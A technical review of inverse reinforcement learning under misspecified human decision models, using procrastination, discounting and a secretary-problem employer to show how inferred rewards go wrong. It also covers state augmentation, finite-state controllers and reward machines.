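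Both of these newer methods still assume that an agent's choice depends only on its present state. Neither fits an employer who counts candidates, wants only the best applicant and never acts at random. Such an employer could easily appear to have unusual preferences, low ability or a high temperature.

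## How far the inferred reward goes wrong when the decision model is wrong

An observer who assumes the wrong link between reward and behaviour will blame the mismatch between predicted and observed behaviour on the agent's goals or on noise. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a case in which the observer makes these two mistakes in turn.

### A procrastinator who seems not to care

The agent is Alice, the procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task. The observer knows that the work gives her a reward of −1 but has to infer R, her reward for finishing. Alice relaxes for eight days and does the task on the ninth.

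Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of her. In one, she is optimal apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. The other also allows for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. After she has waited six days, an observer using the first model is almost certain that R is less than 1, which would mean the task isn't worth doing, while an observer using the second never becomes confident of that.

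A rough calculation explains the first observer's confidence. If the task were clearly worth doing, working tomorrow would be almost as good as working today on any day but the last. A noisy but otherwise optimal Alice would therefore wait on each of those days with probability at most about 1/2, and would wait six days in a row with probability at most about 1/64. If the task were not worth doing and there were little noise, she would almost always wait. Six days of waiting then favour "she doesn't care" by at least about 64 to 1.

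When Alice finally does the task, the first observer's estimate of R returns to roughly where it began, and the observer has learned almost nothing about R from nine days of data. The observer expects that someone who didn't care would never do the task and someone who cared would do it at once, so it concludes that her choices are mostly noise.

Hyperbolic discounting gives utility t days away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), so the weight drops most between today and tomorrow. Suppose k is 1, the work has a utility of −1, and a reward with utility R arrives ten days after the work. Working today is then worth −1 + R/11 to Alice, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + R/12. She prefers tomorrow whenever R is below 66. On the last day she can't put the work off any longer, and she does it if R is above 11. So the reward could be 60 times as large as the disutility of the work, and Alice would still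 leave the task to the ninth day.

Alice's procrastination is a bias, not a history-dependent rule, but the error has the same cause in both cases. The agent departs from optimal behaviour in a regular way that the observer's model cannot produce, as when an employer who counts candidates looks noisy in the small model. The employer's case is harder to fix. One extra parameter was enough for Alice because the state already contained everything her rule used, but no discounting parameter would let a model based on position count candidates.

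### Which wrong models do no harm

Every model of human decisions is wrong to some degree, so an observer needs to know which errors they can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a decision model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The agent has a true reward R* and behaves according to g, so the observer sees the policy g(R*). The observer assumes a different model, f, and finds a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). If R_h is always equivalent to R*, then f is robust to this error.

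Skalse and Abate use two standards for when two rewards are equivalent. The weaker one requires the rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Under either standard, f must also identify the reward well enough when f is correct, and must be able to produce every policy that g can.

| Assumed model | Errors that keep the optimal policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
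|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

An observer who assumes optimality treats every action the agent takes as one of the best available, so any mistake by the agent leads to a wrong inference. The Boltzmann model tolerates mistakes much better under the weaker standard, because their distribution doesn't matter as long as the best action in each state is also the most common one.

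The same reasoning applies to a single agent with a single goal, such as an employer who wants only the best of 80 applicants. Suppose an observer has unlimited data, uses the small model and assumes that the employer is Boltzmann-rational. In each state, the inferred reward will favour whichever choice the employer makes more often. The table shows what an assistant would do if it took over the hiring and pursued that reward. The calculations are original to this report.

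| Employer's rule | Employer's success | What the assistant does | Assistant's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive non-candidate, k = 15 | 35.2% | Rejects 27, takes the next candidate | 37.1% |
| Accept the third candidate | 14.3% | Rejects 3, takes the next candidate | 12.9% |
| Accept the fifth candidate | 21.7% | Rejects everyone until forced to hire the last | 1.3% |

The small model cannot express any of these rules, but the consequences differ greatly from rule to rule. An employer who waits for fifteen non-candidates accepts more often than not from position 28 onwards, and the best rule accepts from position 30. The observer's mistake about how this employer decides is almost harmless, and the assistant does slightly better than the employer.

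The fifth-candidate employer produces the worst result, although five is the best setting for that kind of rule. Even late in a search that is still going, the current candidate is more likely to be one of the first four than the fifth. The probability of accepting is therefore below a half at every position and reaches only 49% at the end, so an observer would infer that the employer prefers to reject everyone.

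### A small error in the discount factor

The 2023 analysis classifies two rewards only as equivalent or not, so it cannot distinguish a slight error from a severe one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly the right ranking of policies, contrary to what the 2023 analysis presumed.

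They measure the difference between two rewards with a distance called STARC. It first removes differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping and overall scale, and then compares what is left. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. A model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

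1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
4. f and g are different.

The theorem on discounting applies to any model f_γ whose policies do not change under potential shaping with discount factor γ, including the optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, however small the difference, then f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂ for any ε < 0.5. This holds whatever discount factor the distance uses, and in every environment where the choice of action affects the next state in at least one state.

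Suppose a person can walk straight to work, which is worth 0, or stop at a café. Queuing gives a reward of −1, and the coffee gives a reward of 2 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, stopping is worth −1 + 0.90 × 2 = 0.8. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 stops 69% of the time.

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 needs a reward that also makes the café worth 0.8. A cost of 1.02 and a benefit of 2 meet this condition, and that reward is nearly right. But a cost of 181.2 and a benefit of 200 fit exactly as well, since −181.2 + 0.91 × 200 = 0.8. At the person's real discount factor, this second reward makes the café worth −1.2. A machine that pursued it on the person's behalf would always walk past the café. The STARC distance between this reward and the true one is 1, the maximum.

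Few observers would choose the second reward, because almost any prior would give more probability to the smaller numbers. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition describes the worst case, in which one bad pair of rewards can break the guarantee. Restricting the possible rewards could restore the guarantee, provided the true reward is still among them. The theorem therefore shows that when the discount factor is slightly wrong, the data alone cannot rule out a large error in the inferred reward, so any safeguard has to come from the prior.

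A similar theorem shows that, for any continuous model, including the Boltzmann one, a tiny difference between the policy the model predicts and the one the agent follows can reverse the inferred ranking. For example, someone who very slightly prefers tea and someone who very slightly prefers coffee both choose almost at random, so their policies are nearly identical. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size does not help, because potential shaping can bring a reward up to that size without affecting any choice. This matters for short records because action frequencies in a small sample differ from the true ones. The risk is greatest when the agent's choices show only weak preferences.

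### Using the reward somewhere else

Even with a correct model, an observer may not be able to identify the reward well enough for every purpose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when the Boltzmann model is correct, the only changes to the reward that the observer cannot detect are potential shaping and changes that move reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected reward the same. Neither affects the ranking of policies in the environment where the observer learned the reward, so the ambiguity is harmless there.

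The ambiguity can become serious when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. One possible reward function gives 2 for reaching A and nothing for B, and another gives 2 for B and nothing for A. The action is worth 1 on average under either, so behaviour is the same. If the action later always leads to A, it is worth 2 under the first and nothing under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards with the same Boltzmann policy can be at the maximum distance from each other if the transition probabilities change at all. A reward inferred from searches where applicants arrive in random order is not guaranteed to be accurate if they start arriving in a different order.

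### What carries over to rules with memory

The theorems so far assume that a policy depends only on the present state. They still apply to a history-dependent rule if the observer uses only how often each action occurs in each state, because these frequencies reveal only the matching Markov policy. All the negative results therefore hold for such an observer, as in the table of employers.

The theorems do not cover an observer who also uses the order of choices within a search, and that order can reveal that the assumed model is wrong. They describe what happens with unlimited data, and Skalse and Abate list finite data and non-Markov environments among the extensions still to be made. A bad result with unlimited data is a warning for short records too, but a good result does not show that six steps are enough.

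Some rules reveal nothing about the reward under any model. If an employer would take the third candidate regardless of what they wanted from the search, every reward leads to the same behaviour. An observer can learn about the reward only if the rule or its setting depends on what the employer wants.

One of the papers, Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024, published in conference proceedings in 2025), does let policies depend on the whole past. Skalse and Abate study three types of agents whose preferences, like Alice's, change over time. A resolute agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. A naïve agent makes a new plan at every step without expecting to abandon it. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them.

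If Alice values the task at 30 and discounts as before, her best plan on the first day is to work on the second day. A resolute Alice does so. A naïve Alice puts the work off every day until the ninth. A sophisticated Alice works on the fourth day, because she foresees that if she waits any longer, she will wait until the ninth. All three have the same reward and discounting, so an observer who knew both could still mispredict when Alice will work.

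The resolute agent is the closest of the three to a history-dependent rule, since its choice in a given state can depend on how much time has passed. Skalse and Abate describe exactly which rewards an observer cannot tell apart for Boltzmann versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, but they leave the resolute case partly open because of this time dependence.

They also prove a result that covers all three. Suppose the observer models the agent's discounting perfectly but wants to use the reward with a different kind of discounting, one that gives the next step a different weight. In almost any environment that is sure to end, every reward has an alternative that produces the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under the new discounting. So even an observer with a perfect model of Alice's procrastination might not be able to infer what she would do if she discounted exponentially.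 Steinhardt and Evans avoided this problem because their observer already knew the penalty for working and had only one number to infer.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot learn both a person's decision model and their reward from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. Their argument applies even to an observer who knows the person's policy and the environment perfectly.

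Their first result is almost trivial. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that three useless explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For an employer who takes the third candidate, these would be:

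- The employer wants nothing and just follows the rule.
- The employer is rewarded for each choice the rule makes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The employer is penalised for each choice the rule makes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof uses the fact that any explanation of a policy contains enough information to generate it. Adding a few lines to a program for the true pair therefore makes it output the policy, and a few more make it output any of the three explanations above. The same is true of a program for the shortest explanation, so none of the three can be much longer than that one.

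A second result is that the opposite reward can explain a person's behavior equally well. If the person pursues R with planner p, they would act the same way with reward −R and a planner that reverses the reward's sign before applying p. The two programs differ by a couple of minus signs, so an observer cannot use simplicity to tell whether the employer wants the best applicant or wants to avoid them.

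Armstrong and Mindermann note that the argument also covers behaviour that is not Markov, since the state can contain the whole history. Adding history to the state may let a model express an employer's rule, but it does not show which parts of the rule reflect the employer's goal and which are mistakes.

The argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. The claim that the true explanation is more complex than the useless ones is also a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail an account of human bias needs. For example, it must explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about opposite rewards is more secure because it does not need the conjecture.

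Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out each other's wishes all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few weak ones would be enough. Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem, because what they say about their values can depend on the order of the questions.

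Most IRL methods avoid the problem by fixing a model of the planner in advance. The theorem implies that an observer cannot infer this model from behaviour and simplicity alone, but it does not imply that a good fixed model will fail. The fixed model may, however, be misspecified.

### When a known bias reveals more

A bias can be useful to an observer who knows about it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared rational and biased agents in simulations, where the true reward is known. They produced the biases by changing parts of the equation an optimal agent uses to calculate values. For example, an agent could be short-sighted, overestimate the chance of good outcomes, or believe it had more control over events than it did.

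The first tests used 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps, knew the agent's bias exactly, and calculated the posterior probability of each reward. Every kind of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did. The advantage was largest with 30 steps. Chan and colleagues found similar results in a small grid world and a driving task.

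Rational agents with different goals often behave the same way. A rational Alice would do her task on the first day whether it was worth 2 or 20. In the driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whatever speed they prefer. A short-sighted driver who likes to go fast starts to pass on the right, so an observer who knows the driver is short-sighted can infer that preference.

Chan and colleagues picked the best setting for each bias. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made the inference worse, so their result does not mean that biased people are generally easier to understand. All their agents also followed Markov policies. A history-dependent rule could be informative in the same way, but only if the observer knew the rule and the rule's setting varied with the reward.

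In the same study, when the observer treated a biased agent as merely noisy, the inference could be worse than keeping the prior. This is possible because the score penalizes confident mistakes. With 64 equally likely rewards, the prior gives the true one a probability of 1/64, but a misled observer may give it 1/1000. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still worked better than treating the agent as noisy.

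### Whether a better model gives a better reward

The last finding suggests that partial improvements to a model are worthwhile. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for conditions that would guarantee this. They agree with Skalse and Abate about the worst case, and construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so halving the error in the model halves this upper bound. They report that results from control tasks, with both simulated and human data, support the theory.

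Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' assumptions. One is that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL and is not true in the café example. Another is strong log-concavity, a mathematical condition; Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it usually holds. Skalse and Abate also criticise the measure of error, the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. By that measure, doubling a reward can be a large error without changing any preference, and reversing the sign of a very small reward is a small error even though it reverses every preference.

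These objections weaken the guarantee more than the practical advice. A strong enough prior can pick out a single reward, as it would for the café, and the results of Chan and colleagues do not depend on the disputed assumptions. For history-dependent rules, the harder question is how large the model's error is to begin with. A noisy cutoff rule is already a good approximation for the employer who waits for fifteen non-candidates. But the employer who takes the fifth candidate accepts a candidate in position 70 less than half the time, while a Boltzmann-rational employer who wants the best applicant would accept one there more often than not. A bound proportional to an error of that size guarantees little, and adjusting the noise will not reduce the error much while the model ignores how many candidates have appeared.

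## Adding history to the state and what it costs

If a model ignores how many candidates have appeared, an obvious repair is to add that number to the state. This is called state augmentation. It adds a record or summary of the past to the state, so that a history-dependent rule becomes an ordinary Markov policy on a larger set of states. It always works in principle, because the state can contain the entire past. In practice, the observer needs more computation and data, and may infer a reward that describes the employer's rule instead of the goal behind it.

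### How augmentation works

The observer chooses a summary h of the past and treats the pair (s, h) as the new state. The summary must contain everything the rule uses, so that two histories with the same s and h always lead to the same choice. The observer must also be able to update h at each step from the old state, the action and the new position, without looking further back.

For the candidate count rule, the number of candidates so far, c, meets both conditions. If an employer in state (s, c) rejects, the next state is (j, c + 1) with probability s/(j(j − 1)), as in the small model. The rule "accept if c equals m" is then a Markov policy. For the successive non-candidate rule, the previous candidate's position p is enough. The state is (p, s), a rejection leads to (s, j), and the employer accepts if s − p − 1 is at least k. The two searches that looked identical at position 6 now differ,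 since search A has p = 3 and c = 3, while search B has p = 5 and c = 4.

The second condition is easy to overlook. For the rule "accept the fifth candidate", a yes-or-no note of whether four candidates have already appeared is enough to determine every choice. But the observer cannot tell from the note alone when to change it from no to yes, so they also have to keep the count.

*Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* points out that models of animal behaviour often predict the next action from the previous one, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning usually depends on the current state. Combining the two requires including previous actions in the state.

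### Counting the states

Qiao and Beling wrote that a state space able to express all three rules would be exponentially larger than theirs. Whether that is true depends on which summary of the history the state includes. The counts below are original calculations for 80 applicants and leave out the extra state for searches that run out of candidates.

| What the state contains | Number of states | Rules it can express |
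|---|---|---|
| Position of the present candidate | 80 | Cutoff |
| Position, and the previous candidate's position | 3,161 | Cutoff, successive non-candidate |
| Position, and the number of candidates so far | 3,161 | Cutoff, candidate count |
| All three of these | 82,240 | All three |
| Positions of all candidates so far | 2⁷⁹, about 6 × 10²³ | Any rule based on when candidates appeared |

Adding the previous candidate's position to the state makes each pair of positions a separate state. There are 80 × 79/2 = 3,160 pairs. The first applicant, who has no predecessor, adds one more state, for a total of 3,161.

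Adding the number of candidates to the state happens to give the same total. The first applicant is always a candidate, so a candidate in position s > 1 is at least the second and at most the s-th. That leaves s − 1 possible counts, which again sum to 3,160 over s = 2 to 80, plus one for the first applicant.

Suppose the state includes both the candidate count and the previous candidate's position. If the previous candidate was in position 1, the present candidate must be the second, which gives 79 states, one for each later position. If the previous candidate was in a later position p, the count can take p − 1 values and the present position can take 80 − p, which gives (p − 1)(80 − p) states. The sum of these from p = 2 to 79 is 82,160. Adding the 79 states and one for the first applicant gives 82,240.

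In the full record, each applicant between the first and the present one either was or was not a candidate, so there are 2^(s−2) histories that end in position s. These add up to 2⁷⁹ − 1, and the first applicant makes it 2⁷⁹. (The employer also sees how the non-candidates rank, and a record of that would be larger still.)

So "exponentially larger" is accurate for a state space that stores the full record, but not for one that only has to express these three rules. If the number of applicants doubled to 160, the state space with both summaries would grow about eightfold, to 670,080 states, while the one with the full record would grow to 2¹⁵⁹.

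An observer who knew the rule's setting could use even fewer states. For the successive non-candidate rule with k = 15, the state only has to include the position and whether at least 15 non-candidates came just before, which gives 144 states. For the rule that accepts the fifth candidate, it has to include the position and a count of candidates that stops at five, which gives 311. These numbers are smaller because the observer knows the rule before looking at the data, and an observer who knows less has to include more of the history in the state.

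### Planning in a larger model

Most IRL methods plan again for each reward they try, so a larger model adds computation every time. One planning pass through the small model covers 3,160 possible moves from one candidate to a later one. With both summaries in the state, a pass covers about 1.58 million. If an observer tries 10,000 rewards for each of 300 employers, on a computer that handles a billion moves a second, the small model takes about ten seconds and the larger one about 80 minutes, which is still feasible. Keeping the full record in the state is not feasible, because storing one byte for each state would take about 600 billion terabytes.

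Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, measured how long planning takes for agents that need memory because they cannot see the whole state. When the methods used recorded trajectories, planning took 79% of the computing time on average and more than 99% in some runs.

An observer who does not know which parts of the history matter can define the new state as a window of the last L states, which gives up to |S|^L combinations. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, applied such windows to mice in a maze with 127 locations, where two states make 16,129 combinations and four make about 260 million. They put the computation for a planning step at |S|^(2L), as if any window could follow any other.

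That estimate is very pessimistic, because consecutive windows share all but one of their states and a mouse can only move to a neighbouring location. A tree with 127 locations has 126 passages, so a mouse can make only 379 different moves, including staying put. Ke and colleagues' runs took 15 to 30 minutes with a window of two and two to three hours with a window of four, far less than their formula implies. Memory was a tighter limit than time, and they had to switch graphics processors for the longer window.

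### Too few visits

More data are harder to get than more computing time. Qiao and Beling watched each employer for at most 91 searches. A search through 80 applicants contains about five candidates on average, so 91 searches contain at most about 450 decisions about candidates, and fewer if the employer hires early. Ninety-one of those decisions are about the first applicant, whom nearly every employer rejects. That leaves about 360 decisions for the other states, of which there are 3,160 if the state includes one summary and 82,239 if it includes both.

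They cover them very unevenly. In a search that runs to the end, the probability of meeting candidates in positions p and s, with none in between, is

1/p × p/(s(s − 1)) = 1/(s(s − 1)),

which does not depend on p. In 91 such searches, an observer can expect at least one visit to a pair only if s is 10 or less. That covers 45 of the 3,160 pairs. In the small model, the same searches would visit every position at least once on average, even position 80. An observer would need 6,320 complete searches to expect one visit to each pair.

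The missing visits are also the ones that would show where acceptance begins. An employer with k = 15 accepts nobody before position 17, where each pair turns up about once in 272 searches. The observer would see plenty of early rejections but hardly any repeated evidence about this threshold.

An observer can share evidence between states by assuming that nearby states have similar rewards, as GPIRL does. But the successive non-candidate rule switches abruptly from rejecting to accepting when the run of non-candidates reaches k, and a smooth reward would blur that switch. The length of the run would be a better coordinate than the two positions, because the switch would then occur at the same value throughout the search. The observer would again need a good guess about the rule to choose this coordinate.

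Extra detail can do harm even with far more data. Choi and Kim tested a simulated rover that searches for valuable rocks, using 2,000 trajectories of 200 steps. With 11 well-chosen features in the reward, one of their methods found a policy worth 20.84, close to the expert's 21.11. With 1,024 features, in principle one for each state and action, the same method took almost nine hours and found a policy worth −26.42. Their other two methods found policies worth 17.83 and 19.05 with the same 1,024 features, so the harm depends on the method as well as the number of features.

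Short records cause a further problem at the start. Ke and colleagues fill the window with placeholders until the record is long enough. In a six-step trajectory with a window of four, the first three steps would have incomplete histories. If the observer began watching partway through, the placeholders would also take the place of events that had happened.

### A reward for following the rule

Even with unlimited data, there would still be a problem with interpreting the inferred reward. In the secretary problem, adding history to the state achieves nothing if the reward still depends only on position. A Boltzmann-rational employer would accept a candidate in position 30 with the same probability whatever came before. The larger model permits policies that use history, but planning produces one only if the reward also depends on history.

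If the reward may depend on history, the observer can easily find one that fits the employer who waits for 15 non-candidates. The reward is 1 for hiring a candidate who follows at least 15 non-candidates, −1 for hiring any other candidate, and 0 for rejecting. If later rewards count for slightly less, the best policy is exactly the employer's rule, but the observer can't tell from this reward that the employer wants the best applicant.

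Suppose an assistant could see all 80 applications at once. It could hire the best applicant every time if it knew the employer's goal, but if it pursued the reward for following the rule, it would still wait for 15 non-candidates and succeed 35.2% of the time.

The next table repeats the earlier comparison for an assistant that takes over ordinary searches, with a column for a state that includes both summaries. The assumptions are the same, and the figures are original calculations.

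| Employer's rule | Employer's success | Assistant using the small model | Assistant using the augmented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive non-candidate, k = 15 | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.2% |
| Accept the third candidate | 14.3% | 12.9% | 14.3% |
| Accept the fifth candidate | 21.7% | 1.3% | 21.7% |

Adding history to the state prevents the disaster in the last row. It also removes the small accidental improvement in the first row, because the assistant now copies the employer exactly, mistakes included. This perfect fit is useful for predicting or imitating the employer, but an observer who wants to help the employer has learned less than the fit suggests. The observer also loses a warning sign, because the employer's choices no longer look noisy, as they did in the small model.

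History sometimes belongs in the state for a better reason, which is that good decisions can depend on it even when the reward does not. In Robbins' problem, past applicants' scores affect the present applicant's prospects, so an employer with a simple goal has good reason to remember them. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings also needs its history, because it has to infer the rest from what it has already seen.

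### Learning to repeat the last action

Adding past actions to the state is risky. In imitation learning, which trains a model to copy an expert's actions directly, researchers call this risk the copycat problem. It is a form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that accompanies an action instead of its cause.

Suppose an observer records a car once a second, and the driver starts or stops about once a minute. A model that always repeats the previous action is right 59 times out of 60 without any information about traffic lights. If that model drove the car, it would never set off from a standstill, and once moving it would never stop for a red light.

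IRL offers some protection because the predicted actions have to follow from a reward and a plan. But if the state contains the previous action, the reward function can reward the agent for repeating it. This is another way of rewarding the agent for following its rule, and it fits almost any behaviour that changes slowly.

The secretary problem avoids this danger because every earlier action in an unfinished search was a rejection. Sometimes, though, the decision does depend on the previous action, as with the shopper who always waits one evening and goes on the second. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* also cites robotics work that benefited from including recent actions in the state.

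A good check is to let the model act on its own output for a while, since a model that merely copies earlier actions predicts single steps well but soon gets stuck. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) inferred objectives that switched as mice hunted crickets, and objectives that changed gradually as mice learned a maze. Their models predicted held-out actions and also generated long stretches of behaviour that reproduced key features of the mice's performance.

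### Finite-state controllers

A good summary of the history can be small even when the number of possible histories is very large. Choi and Kim worked with partially observable MDPs, in which the agent receives an observation at each step instead of seeing the state. One of their test problems has two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The reward is −100 for opening the wrong door and +10 for opening the right one. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

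With three actions and two observations, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible histories after ten steps. The agent can ignore nearly all of that detail, because it only needs to know how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. Hearing the tiger once on the left raises the probability that it is there from 50% to 85%, and hearing it there again raises the probability to 97%. If the agent hears it once on each side, the probability is back at 50%.

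Choi and Kim represent such memories as finite-state controllers. A controller has a fixed number of nodes, each with an action and an arrow to follow for every possible observation. The agent takes the action at its current node, makes an observation and follows the matching arrow to the next node. The best controller for the tiger problem has five nodes. An agent using it listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the door on the opposite side and starts again. Across Choi and Kim's five problems, the expert's controller had between 2 and 18 nodes.

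The employers' rules fit this format well. Suppose the controller observes only whether each applicant is a candidate. Accepting the fifth candidate takes five nodes, four to count the candidates so far and one to hire. Waiting for 15 non-candidates takes 17 nodes, and a cutoff of 29 takes 30. The cutoff rule needs the most memory here because the controller has to track the position, though it needs no memory when the state contains the position.

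Choi and Kim look for rewards that would make the expert's known controller optimal, requiring that no small change to it would increase the expected reward. Listing every way to change one node's action and all its arrows gives 4.63 × 10¹⁵ possibilities for an 18-node controller with four actions and 11 observations. Using a theorem from the planning literature, they instead checked changes to single arrows, with extra checks for actions the expert never takes. This left 3,260 conditions, which took about six seconds.

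The inferred rewards show the identifiability problem. The 18-node controller belongs to a problem in which one of two places is heaven, worth 1, and the other is hell, worth −1. The agent has to visit a priest first to learn which is which. The inferred reward gives 1 for each move the expert makes, including the moves towards the priest. An agent pursuing this reward would do as well as the expert in this maze. But if the priest moved, the agent would still go to the priest's old location, because it is rewarded for copying the expert's moves rather than for learning which place is heaven.

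Choi and Kim got a worse result on the rover problem when they worked from the full controller. The expert's policy was optimal under the inferred reward, but so was another policy, whose value under the true reward was 13.42 below the expert's 21.11. They suggest that preferring rewards with large margins and few non-zero entries led to a poor choice among the many rewards that fitted. More memory in the policy did not help with that choice.

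### Reward machines

A reward machine puts the memory in the reward instead. It is a small device with its own internal states. At each step it receives a label for what just happened, and this label and the current internal state determine the reward and the next internal state. For a robot that has to bring coffee to an office, one internal state could mean that the robot has no coffee and another that it has some. Reaching the office earns a reward only in the second state.

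The robot's location and the machine's internal state together form the state of an ordinary MDP. With |S| locations and |Y| internal states, this MDP has at most |S| × |Y| states, so adding the machine multiplies the number of states by at most |Y| rather than raising it to a power.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer the reward machine from behaviour alone. For each machine they consider, they trace the recorded labels through it to find its internal state at every step. They then solve the combined MDP and calculate the probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent would have taken the observed actions. The prior favours simple machines, in which most transitions give no reward and leave the internal state unchanged.

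There are too many machines to try them all. With four internal states, three labels and two possible rewards, there are 8¹², or about 69 billion. Topper and colleagues search by simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the present machine R₁ and moves to the changed machine R₂ with probability

min(1, [P(D | R₂)/P(D | R₁)]^(1/T) × P(R₂)/P(R₁)).

The temperature T starts high so that the search moves freely, then falls as the search continues. Topper and colleagues apply T only to the likelihood, because the prior would otherwise have almost no influence against so much data.

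They tested the method on three grid worlds.

| Task | Internal states | Recorded runs | Steps per run | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge without getting wet or burnt | 3 | 1,000 | 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 3 | 100 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deliver strong or weak coffee | 4 | 300 | 100 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner beat the experts at delivering coffee because the experts made random errors and the learner did not. Copying the experts' actions could not have achieved this, which shows the value of inferring a reward when the agent really has one that depends on history. Topper and colleagues ran the search three times for each task and kept the best result.

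However, the conditions favored the observer. It knew the number of internal states and the possible reward values, and had between 10,000 and 30,000 steps of data. The records also began at the start of each run. If an observer saw only the last few steps of a coffee delivery, it would have to guess the robot's internal state.

For an employer whose rule is to hire the fifth candidate, a reward machine would count candidates and give a reward for hiring the fifth. The machine is compact and predicts the employer's choices correctly, but it represents the decision rule as something the employer wants. Unlike the coffee robot's goal, the employer's goal does not depend on history.

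### Hidden modes and a window of past states

Ke and colleagues' method, SWIRL, combines a window of past states with hidden modes. A mode is an unobserved condition, such as seeking water or heading home, with its own reward function. At each step the animal acts according to its current mode and may then switch to another, with a probability that depends on the current mode and the animal's location. Within a mode, the reward and policy depend on the last L states.

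The modes are also a form of memory. A mouse that drank a minute ago and one that has not drunk for an hour can be in the same place but in different modes. The observer has to infer the modes together with the rewards, but does not have to specify in advance what each mode means.

SWIRL does this by alternating between two steps. It first plans with the current rewards and calculates the probability of each mode at every moment, given the whole trajectory. It then adjusts the rewards and switching probabilities to make the recorded actions more probable. Because this procedure can settle on a poor solution, Ke and colleagues ran it from 20 random starting points and kept the ten runs that fitted the training data best.

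The first test used simulated data from a grid of 25 squares, with 200 trajectories of 500 steps. The simulated animal alternated between going home and seeking water, and water was available only once per visit. Of the versions compared, only the one with a window of two and location-dependent switching recovered the rewards accurately.

The main test used recordings of ten thirsty mice that moved freely for seven hours in a dark maze with 127 locations, where a port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. Ke and colleagues cut the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 points, fitted the models to 80% of them and tested on the rest. With three modes, a window of two predicted the held-out actions better than a window of one, and windows of three and four did better still. Location-dependent switching also improved the predictions. They show these gains in plots without giving numbers,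 so it is hard to tell how much the added history helped.

In the water-seeking mode, the inferred reward was 1.0 for arriving at the port from elsewhere, 0.7 for staying there and 0.9 for leaving. Ke and colleagues welcome this as an interpretable reward that a model without history would miss. It matches the port's design, but the mice may not value leaving at all. They may just want water and know that the port stays dry for a minute and a half after a drink. If the state included the time since the last drink, a simple reward for drinking might explain the same behaviour. The history-dependent reward predicts the mice's behaviour well, but part of it probably describes how the water port works.

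Adding history did not help with a second group of mice, which wandered around an empty arena. The data were 159 sequences of 300 short behaviours, drawn from a set of nine that included running and grooming. A window of two predicted held-out behaviour worse than a window of one. Ke and colleagues attribute this to their preparation of the data, which merged repeats of the same behaviour and dropped the rarer ones, so that one step back could cover very different lengths of time. They also take the result as a sign that behaviour in these sequences depends on no more history than a window of one covers. But if the preparation scrambled the timing, the result is weak evidence about the mice's memory.

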